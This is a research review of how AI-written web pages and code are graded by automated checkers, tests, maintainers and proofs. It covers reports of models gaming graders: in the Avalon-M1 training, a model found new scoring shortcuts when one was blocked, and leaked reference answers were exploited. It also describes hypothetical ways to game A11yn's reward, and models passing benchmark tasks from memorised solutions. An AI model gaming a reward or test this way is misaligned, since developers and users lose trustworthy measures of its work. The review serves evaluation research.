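Developers can also use a checker's reports to improve the pages a model writes, either by training the model to avoid violations or by giving an agent instructions and letting it run the checker as it works. Both approaches sharply reduce the number of violations the checker reports. There is much less evidence about faults the checker can't detect, and some of it suggests that repairing one fault can introduce another.

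### Training a model on axe-core's reports

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. *A11yn* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for writing code, with axe-core scoring the outputs.

The training data consisted of 6,800 requests for web pages, such as a careers page for a design studio, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in 68 categories. For each request, the model wrote six pages. A program opened every page in a browser, ran axe-core and counted the faulty elements at each of the checker's four levels of severity. It then calculated a penalty and a reward:

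penalty = 0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical

reward = 2 − penalty, or 0 if the penalty exceeds 2

A page with two contrast errors, which axe-core classes as serious, gets a penalty of 0.6 and a reward of 1.4. Seven contrast errors reduce the reward to zero, so a page with 70 gets the same reward as a page with seven.

The training method, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the six pages with one another:

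advantage = (reward − average reward of the six) / standard deviation of the six

Suppose three of the pages have no violations and the other three have two contrast errors each. The rewards are 2 and 1.4, the average is 1.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes all the code in the first three pages more likely and all the code in the others less likely. Another term in the formula penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour.

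If one of the three clean pages contains a keyboard trap, its advantage is still +1, and training reinforces the trap along with the rest of the page. Traps won't necessarily become more common, because the low-scoring pages may contain just as many. But the reward doesn't directly measure faults that axe-core can't detect, so their number will change only if they tend to occur with detectable faults, or if avoiding detectable faults has side effects.

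### What the 60% fall measures

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 300 requests based on real web pages. Their main measure, the Inaccessibility Rate, is

(1 × minor + 2 × moderate + 3 × serious + 4 × critical) / total number of elements

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate violations | 1,149 | 231 |
| Serious violations | 978 | 481 |
| Critical violations | 40 | 24 |
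| Weighted total | 5,392 | 1,918 |
| Inaccessibility Rate | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The rate fell by 60%. (The trained model's counts actually give a weighted total of 2,001, but the difference barely affects the result.) Despite its name, the rate isn't the share of elements that are inaccessible. If every element on a page had one serious violation, the page's rate would be 3.

About half of the fall in the weighted total comes from two of Deque's best-practice rules. One requires all content to be inside landmarks, and its violations fell from 894 to 143. The other requires a main landmark, and its violations fell from 164 to 17. A model can satisfy both by wrapping the whole page in a single `main` element. Landmarks help screen reader users move around a page, so this is an improvement, but it doesn't bring the page closer to conformance. Without these two rules, the weighted total still falls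 by about half. Contrast errors fell by 40%, from 702 to 418.

The only measure that didn't come from axe-core was GPT-4.1's rating of the pages' appearance from 1 to 5, which stayed at 3.6. This is some evidence that the model didn't avoid violations by writing much worse pages, but the rating doesn't measure accessibility. No one audited the pages, and axe-core supplied both the reward and the test results, so the study can't show whether faults that axe-core misses became more or less common.

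The training data also included few interactive components, where most keyboard and focus faults occur. GPT-4o-mini generated the requests under instructions to leave out interactivity, animation and hover effects and to focus on static elements.

The paper's opening illustration shows how a fault can remain when the checker no longer detects it. On the original model's page, a link to the next page contains only an image of an arrow with no text alternative. In the trained model's version, the text alternative is "Right arrow icon". This passes axe-core's rules, but someone using a screen reader still doesn't learn where the link leads. A second link, to the site's "about" page, reads "Click this link!" in both versions.

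Yoon and colleagues interpret the fall in links without text, from 129 to 47, as a sign that the trained model writes descriptive links. The fall can't support that conclusion, because axe-core's rule requires only that a link have some text.

### Instructions that match the tests

Instructions in the prompt can make a model's pages more accessible without any training. In Microsoft's benchmark, which combines axe-core with handwritten tests of each component, 12% of pages passed when the prompt didn't mention accessibility. Adding the sentence "All output MUST be accessible" raised this to 37%, and a page of detailed instructions raised it to 60%.

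Microsoft also tested a skill, a package of guidance and supporting files that an agent can consult when needed. With the skill, 82% of pages passed on the first attempt, and 86% passed after a second message asked the agent to test and repair its work.

The guidance closely matches the tests. The benchmark checks whether a shopping page has a skip link, whether a form visibly marks its required fields and whether focus moves into a dialog when it opens. The detailed instructions require all three. The skill also specifies where to attach the help text in a group of checkboxes, a detail models nearly always got wrong without guidance. It has the agent run automated tests on the final version, preferably with axe-core, so an agent that follows it can see part of its grade before submitting.

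Being able to run the checker probably matters most for models with many contrast errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the most axe-core failures without guidance. Its pass rate was 21% with the detailed instructions and 83% with the skill.

Microsoft's results also allow a comparison between a requirement that the instructions mention and one that they don't. WCAG requires common form fields, such as name and email address, to declare their purpose in the code so that browsers can fill them in. The benchmark tests this, but the detailed instructions cover it only by asking generally for WCAG level AA. The table gives failure rates for five of the eight contact-form prompts, with about 200 pages in each cell.

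| Requirement | No guidance | One sentence | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly mark required fields (in the instructions) | 56% | 38% | 1.5% |
| Declare each field's purpose (not in the instructions) | 42% | 32% | 28.5% |

The one-sentence reminder reduced both failure rates. The detailed instructions then almost eliminated failures of the requirement they mentioned, but made little further difference to failures of the other requirement. Two requirements are a small sample, and one may be harder for models than the other. Still, this pattern suggests that the overall rise to 60% overstates the improvement on requirements that neither the instructions nor the tests cover.

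The gains can be real even though the guidance matches the tests. A dialog that takes focus is better for keyboard users, whether or not the instructions asked for it. But finding out how accessible the pages have become requires testing them for things the guidance doesn't mention.

### Skills that raised the score and broke websites

Huq and colleagues had coding agents build complete websites, then repeated 24 of those builds with each of two skills from GitHub. One was a general guide to auditing accessibility, and the other contained three scripts for calculating contrast.

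| | No skill | General skill | Contrast skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score (out of 100) | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with a contrast violation | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |

Both skills significantly improved accessibility scores, but every site still had violations. The general skill raised the scores of 19 sites and lowered those of the other five. It reduced contrast violations about as much as the specialised skill did.

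The guidance again overlapped with the grading. Without a skill, no agent ran an accessibility check. With the contrast skill, agents ran checks in 19 of the 24 builds, and 157 of the 166 checks used the supplied scripts. With the general skill, agents ran checks in 11 builds, mostly with tools such as axe-core and Lighthouse. Axe-core was also one of the three checkers used for the score.

The general skill seriously harmed functionality. The share of functional tests that a site passed fell by 19 percentage points on average. It fell from 93.06% to 62.5% for the meal planners and from 100% to 87.5% for the travel journals. The lower averages exactly match what would happen if three of the eight planners and one of the eight journals failed every test while the rest passed everything. In that case, the skill usually did no harm but occasionally broke the whole site. A site that breaks early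 also gives the checkers fewer screens to inspect, which could raise its accessibility score. The averages alone aren't enough to confirm either possibility.

Huq and colleagues also found that the general skill led some agents to introduce a new fault. They gave controls longer hidden labels that left out the words visible on the screen. These labels may help screen reader users, but they cause problems for people who use voice control. Axe-core's rule for this mismatch was off by default until October 2026, so agents that ran the checker would probably have received no warning.

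Three blind testers provided the only before-and-after comparison that didn't depend on automated checks. Each tried two versions of three sites, one built without a skill and one with the general skill. In total, they reported 38 issues without the skill and 32 with it. The number fell for five of the nine pairings of tester and site, stayed the same for three and rose for one. This suggests the skill helped slightly, but the sample is small, and practice with one version of a site may have affected how the testers fared with the other.

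### Perfect scores for useless pages

A high score doesn't guarantee even basic usability. The web developer Manuel Matuzović built a deliberately unusable page that received a perfect accessibility score from Lighthouse, which uses axe-core. His example doesn't show how often this happens unintentionally, or whether a model in training would find the same loopholes.

Reports from other training projects suggest that models find loopholes. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model in 147 environments, each combining tasks with a grader. During training, they made 305 fixes across 114 of the code repositories behind these environments. Some fixes repaired ordinary breakdowns, but many closed ways to score well without doing the task. In 60 environments, for example, the feedback to the model revealed some of the reference answers. When the team blocked one shortcut,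 the model often found another. The team discovered many of the problems by reading what the model had done, after code reviews had missed them.

Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that trivial answers, such as an empty file, score about zero. A11yn's reward would fail this test. A page with only a title, a declared language and a main heading inside a `main` element should have no violations, so it would earn the full reward of 2 whatever the user had asked for. The trained model didn't produce pages this empty, since its appearance score held up. But its pages seem to have become slightly smaller, with roughly a tenth fewer elements, judging by the published rates.

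*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different kind of grader, in a project that trained a model to write interactive forms. A language model judge compared each form with a working example, but it could give high marks to forms that looked plausible and had broken controls. The researchers had a simulated user operate a sample of the forms and checked whether the resulting database entry was correct. They revised the scoring rules wherever the judge's marks did not match these outcomes. The same approach would work for accessibility, with expert audits of a sample of pages in place of the database check.

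### Untouched faults and new ones

Two common worries are that optimising for a checker leaves hidden faults in place and that it creates more of them. The evidence for each is different.

The best evidence that unlisted faults persist is Microsoft's result for form fields, where detailed instructions had little effect on a requirement they didn't mention. The design of A11yn's reward also makes this plausible. But calling these faults "untouched" may be too strong. A general reminder about accessibility improved both requirements in the table, and the blind testers reported slightly fewer issues on sites built with the general skill. Training against a checker might also make a model more careful about accessibility in general, but A11yn provides no evidence either way.

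New faults could arise in at least three ways:

- **A repair can hide a fault.** Adding `alt="image"`, one of the semantic faults that Calò and colleagues planted, removes a violation but leaves the fault on the page, where the checker no longer reports it.
- **A repair can damage something else.** The mismatched labels and broken features in Huq and colleagues' study are the clearest examples. Microsoft's detailed instructions also led to slightly more misuse of ARIA, the attributes that describe controls to screen readers. One such error rose from 0.2% to 1.0% of pages, and axe-core can detect it.
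- **A model can learn to write code that the checker can't judge.** When text sits on an image or a colour gradient, axe-core often marks its contrast as needing review and doesn't report a violation. A11yn's reward counts only violations, so a model could raise its score by using more such backgrounds.

There is good evidence that repairs can damage something else, at least when agents follow accessibility instructions. The arrow link in A11yn's illustration is one example of a hidden fault, but nobody has counted how often such faults occur in the trained model's pages. The model might also use backgrounds that axe-core can't evaluate. Yoon and colleagues could easily investigate this by comparing the number of "needs review" results before and after training.

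These risks probably vary by requirement. Text alternatives and labels are easy to fake because any text satisfies the rule. Axe-core has no rule for keyboard traps, so it never prompts a model to try to fix them. Training on the checker would be more likely to leave such faults alone, unless the model also started to build simpler or more complex components.

### An experiment that would settle the question

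The most direct test would be an audit of pages the model wrote before and after training. Researchers would give both versions of the model the same requests, including many for menus, dialogs and forms. They would mix the pages together and remove anything that showed which version wrote them. Two or three experienced auditors would then test each page with a keyboard and a screen reader. The researchers would run axe-core only after the audit, to sort the auditors' findings into faults that it reports and faults that it misses.

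If the number of hidden faults per page stayed the same, training would have had no net effect on them. A rise would support the claim that training creates them, and a fall would show that the benefits extend beyond the checker's rules. The auditors should also record what happened to each type of fault that axe-core reported before training. For instance, they could compare how many images have no text alternative, a poor one or a good one.

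A third version of the model would help isolate the cause. It would receive the same amount of training on the same requests, but with a reward unrelated to accessibility, such as appearance. If hidden faults rose equally in both trained models, the checker wouldn't be the cause. The researchers should also compare the number and complexity of the components, because a model can reduce its faults by building less.

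The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If hidden faults follow a Poisson distribution, with averages of λ₁ per page before training and λ₂ after it, the number of pages needed from each model is about

n = 7.84 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

A study would need about 40 pages from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from two hidden faults per page to three, at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 2.5, it would need about 140 pages from each. It would need more if the faults cluster on a few pages, as they probably do.

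Auditors miss faults too, but this wouldn't bias the comparison much if they missed the same share in both sets of pages. They might be more lenient with the trained model's pages if those looked tidier. Planting a few known faults in both sets would test for this.

Researchers could run a cheaper version without auditors by leaving some of axe-core's rules out of the reward and using them only for testing, or by testing the trained model with handwritten checks like Microsoft's. This would show whether training on some requirements improves compliance with others. It couldn't replace the audit, because the held-out requirements would still be ones that a program can test.

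## Whether the same gap appears in grading code by tests and proofs

Most coding benchmarks grade a model's code by running tests on it, and some projects now have a computer check a mathematical proof about the code. Tests miss faults for much the same reasons as accessibility checkers. They also often reject correct work, which axe-core rarely does. A valid proof rules out every violation of the property it states, so its value depends on whether that property is what people wanted.

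The three kinds of WCAG requirement have counterparts in other software. A program can check whether code follows a project's formatting rules without running it. Checking whether a function gives the right answers requires running it, and a test runs it only on the inputs its writer chose. Judging whether a change does what the user meant, in a way that suits the rest of the project, requires understanding what the request and the code mean.

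### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems released in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well models repair software. Each problem is an issue that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to that code.

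According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model's code change must pass two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass and should still pass after the change.

Suppose someone reports that a function for adding up a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. A FAIL_TO_PASS test checks that the sum of an empty list is 0, and a PASS_TO_PASS test checks that the sum of 2 and 3 is still 5. A patch that returns 0 for any list with fewer than two numbers would be a wrong pass, because it passes both tests but now gives the wrong sum for a list containing only 7. If the first test also required a helper function called `safe_total`, which isn't in the bug report, most correct patches would be wrongly rejected.

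### Correct patches that the tests reject

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. OpenAI found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

In 49 of the 82, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asks for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In 26 problems, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One of these came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description mentions only one, and models that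 fixed that one failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven had other flaws.

The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI's figure is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 problems, though few of those are likely to have tests that reject correct work, since o3 passed them consistently. The audit could also reveal little about incorrect code that passes, because models usually pass problems whose tests are too lenient, so such problems would rarely have been among the 138 audited.

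If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, but some models were passing problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

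To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three had evidently seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the main change in one fix, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another fix from the problem's identifier alone. A model that has memorized the original solution can meet a hidden requirement that a correct but independent patch would miss. Higher scores could therefore reflect exposure to the benchmark more than skill, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

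Tests make this error and axe-core seldom does, mainly because axe-core can leave doubtful cases for a person to review, whereas a test can only pass or fail. Tests taken from a project's history are especially likely to reject correct code because a developer wrote them to confirm one particular change. Microsoft's handwritten accessibility tests, which require a skip link, have the same weakness.

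### Faulty patches that pass

Incorrect code that passes its tests is the closer counterpart to an inaccessible page on which a checker reports no errors. In 2023, the EvalPlus project increased the number of tests for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, about 80-fold. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

Tests for larger problems can also check too little. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

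| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tasks whose main flaw was low test coverage | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Low test coverage can let an incomplete fix pass. The other flaws were overly strict tests, requirements missing from the prompt and misleading prompts. Engineers reported low coverage more than twice as often as the agents did. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incorrect fix that passes is not recorded as a failure.

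The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but by the agents' count only 72.6% were sound, so at least 7.7% of all tasks were both broken and passed. Low coverage can account for at most 4.1 points of that, so models must have passed at least 3.6% of the tasks despite some other flaw. By the engineers' figures, that minimum is 5%. In those cases, the models may have guessed a detail that the prompt left out or remembered it from training. Their code could still be correct, but their score reflects something other than following the request.

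Wrong passes and wrong rejections partly cancel out in an average, so a benchmark can misgrade many patches and still have a plausible overall score. Adding tests reduces wrong passes, but each new test can also reject correct patches for lacking something the request never specified. Reducing both errors requires tests that check a patch's behavior without assuming a particular implementation.

### What maintainers made of passing patches

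For code, the counterpart of a manual audit is a review by a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers wouldn't accept.

In the comparison METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers knew that the patches had passed the tests but not who had written them. They reviewed the code as they normally would, except that they didn't penalise patches for lacking new tests.

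The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged (accepted into the code). They accepted only 68% of these, so maintainers, like accessibility auditors, don't always agree with earlier decisions. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers graded their patches than when tests did. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

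The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches contained bugs or didn't resolve the issue, and some broke other code. Patches of both kinds should have failed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the issue reports didn't spell out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers more often found that its passing patches hadn't solved the problem.

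METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which each model succeeds half of the time:

| Model | Graded by tests | Graded by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

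GPT-5 ranks second when graded by the tests but ties for last when graded by the maintainers, who often objected to its code quality. These estimates are rough because few of the problems take a person very long or very little time. They still suggest that a test suite, like an accessibility checker, can rank models differently than people do.

The study covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review. Some of the style problems would have been easy to fix. The results are therefore better evidence of what a passing grade meant than of what the models could have achieved.

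The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a wrong rejection on only one problem. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model kept failing. METR's sample wasn't random either, and it is small enough that the true share of problems with wrong rejections could be as high as 19%.

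### Automating a maintainer's judgement

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, is meant to grade patches as a maintainer would, without having a maintainer review each one. For the first version, released in June 2026, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, some of which are "blockers", requirements a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, while any other patch earns a weighted share of the remaining points.

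Lu and colleagues use several kinds of grader:

| What is graded | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the patch works | Tests, which a language model may adapt to the patch |
| Whether the project still builds and meets its style rules | The project's own commands |
| Whether the model's new tests are useful | Running them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Whether the patch changes only what it should | Limits on the files and lines changed, sometimes with a language model |
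| Whether the code is well designed | A language model with written criteria |

Adapting the tests addresses the problem of `get_annotation`. If a correct patch gives a function a different name, a language model can change the name in the test and then run it as usual. But the model may also adapt the test to a mistake in the patch. Running new tests on the original code is a simple check, similar to planting a fault, because a test that passes on faulty code can't be detecting the fault. This check doesn't show whether the test would catch other faults.

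One task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning message in a project. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error stream. The program's output is the same as if every line had gone through the function. A blocker still rejects the patch, because if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line of each of these messages would go to the new place.

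Whether that rejection is wrong depends on the specification. A grader that checks only what the program does now should pass the patch, but one that represents a maintainer has good reason to fail it. OpenAI counted rejections of working code as errors, while METR's maintainers rejected some working code. These results are compatible because OpenAI and the maintainers applied different standards.

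Lu and colleagues tested the criteria for both kinds of error before using them. Each task's author wrote a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it could pass, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looked for ways to cheat. The author then wrote four solutions of differing quality to check that their scores spanned 0 to 100%, and other reviewers examined the whole task.

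The evidence that this worked is harder to interpret, because Lu and colleagues describe the same result in two different ways. They report an improvement of 81% over other benchmarks, based on an analysis of what AI agents did on the tasks. In one place they describe it as a lower rate of wrong passes than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another as fewer misgraded attempts of both kinds than in "other leading benchmarks".

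Neither claim comes from comparing the grades with maintainers' decisions on new patches, which is the most direct way to test whether the benchmark predicts merging. The maintainers helped write the criteria, so their decisions would probably agree with the grades, but people often discover what they object to only when they see it. Maintainers could review a random sample of passing and failing patches without knowing the grades, as in METR's study. Outsiders can't easily run this test because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

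Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version, released in October, that largely keeps the same method. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers. Extra blockers lower scores even if models meet each one just as often. For example, a model that meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently, would pass 60% of tasks with 10 blockers and 49% of tasks with 14.

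Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that a careful programmer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a fault in one part of the program and a similar part has the same fault, the model should fix both. OpenAI might count such a test as too wide if the model had no way to infer the requirement. A fair test of thoroughness therefore requires someone to judge what a competent reader would infer.

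Every model that Cognition listed on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 scored lower on 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first but fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50% to 23.9% and from third place to sixth. The new tasks also require larger changes, so the stricter criteria aren't the only possible cause.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code overlooked, and an automated audit found a security flaw in one merged change. A maintainer's approval is therefore an imperfect standard, as is a manual audit.

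### What a proof covers

Even a very good test suite runs a program on only some of its possible inputs. Formal verification avoids this limit by proving that the program has a property stated in a precise mathematical language. A small, trusted program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof. This work used to take experts years, but AI models can now do much of it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. It converted these tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).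 The proofs establish that no input up to a certain size makes the program crash.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the result. For each of 239 test programs, the property is roughly

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and that should always hold). Testing could never establish this. There are 2¹²⁸ different inputs of only 16 bytes, and a computer that tried a million of them per second would need about 10²⁵ years to finish.

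Within its limits, such a proof leaves no coverage gap, because it rules out every fault that could violate the property, including those nobody thought to test for. If the program has such a fault, no valid proof exists until someone fixes the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

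An axe-core failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The reverse is true of proofs, because a completed proof is conclusive about the property it proves, while a failed attempt shows little by itself. The program may be correct and the proof hard to find.

It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. A proof checker rejects any invalid step, however persuasive, so it can't share the author's blind spots as a language model judge can.

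The 239 proofs concern the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them, but they assume that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux system around it is accurate. If the real machine behaves differently, the program could still crash. The property also doesn't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that none of the test programs use.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people still have to trust in another project, which verified security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging app. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and state what the software should do. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can skip the proof but still needs to read those 26,000 lines, because a mistake in them could make a valid proof irrelevant.

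### What the property leaves out

A program that only reads a file and exits never crashes, so it would satisfy the same kind of property that Claude proved, just as an almost empty web page can pass axe-core. The 123 libraries do real work, but the no-crash proofs don't show that they do it correctly, since a library that decompressed every file into the wrong text could still be proved not to crash.

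A proof of a stronger property also covers the program's output. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code meets RFC 1950, the public specification for a compressed data format. That proof rules out many wrong outputs that a no-crash proof would allow. The proofs for Signal establish properties such as forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret even if someone later steals a user's keys. They don't cover whether an app built on that software shows a message in the wrong conversation.

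Some of the most important rules for a program are unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop that lets a customer use a single-use discount code twice doesn't crash, and its code may contain nothing unusual. Someone has to state the rule before anyone can test for this fault or prove its absence. Logic bugs resemble wrong text alternatives, which are also well-formed but harmful.

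Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model can sometimes infer an unstated rule from the surrounding code, much as a judge can recognise that a heading doesn't suit its section. But until someone confirms the rule, the model's conclusion is a judgement and may be wrong.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of some existing software, which led to 16 changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a process doesn't yet establish that the software is correct.

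A model that derives the specification from the code may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. If the code is faulty, the proof would then show only that it meets a faulty specification. Tests that a model writes after producing faulty code carry the same risk. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but notes that people mean different things by "formally verified" and that systems described this way can still have bugs. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs to know which property it establishes.

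A proof about a web page would close part of the gap that checkers leave. In principle, someone could prove that no theme or window size of a site ever shows text with a contrast below 4.5:1, which would cover states that a checker never opens. They could also prove that whenever a control has focus, the Tab key can move focus away from it, which would cover a fault for which axe-core has no rule. However, a proof that every image has a text alternative would not show that the text describes the image, since it would also hold for a site that labels every image "ERCIM logo".

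### Where the comparison with WCAG fails

Tests and proofs can both cover requirements that someone has stated exactly. When a requirement applies to a very large number of states, a proof can cover all of them, while tests usually cover only some. Neither can determine what a requirement means if nobody has specified it.

| Requirement | On a web page | In other software | Tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
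| Exact, for one state | Contrast of one passage as shown | Output for one input | Settle it | Settles it |
| Exact, for every state | No keyboard trap anywhere | No crash on any input | Miss faults in untested states | Settles it within its assumptions |
| Dependent on meaning | Text that describes an image | A change that does what the user meant | Catch what their writer foresaw | Covers only what the property expresses |

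The gap between a checker and an audit is therefore a poor guide to tasks in the first row. It also exaggerates the problem when people write a specification and its tests together. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. According to the prompt, the new program must be at least 5,000 times faster than NetworkX 3.4.2 on a certain kind of problem, and hidden tests will compare the two programs' results.

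Passing that task is strong evidence that the model did what the prompt asked. The existing library gives the right answer for any input and the speed requirement is a number, so nobody has to interpret the request. The new program could still be wrong on inputs that the tests don't include. The task also doesn't ask for code that another developer could maintain, so a model can pass without writing it.

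W3C wrote WCAG for people to interpret, and programmers later wrote checker rules for the parts a program could decide. Many coding benchmarks have a similar history. OpenAI notes that the issues and patches in SWE-Bench Pro came from people working together, often after long discussions, so the description, the solution and the tests don't always match. The description and the tests may leave out some of what the developers agreed on.

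Writing the tests with the specification removes much of this mismatch, but it takes a lot of work. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode would have taken 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A user who asks a coding agent for a small change won't spend 40 hours defining success, so much of what they want will remain unstated, and tests written from the request alone will miss it.
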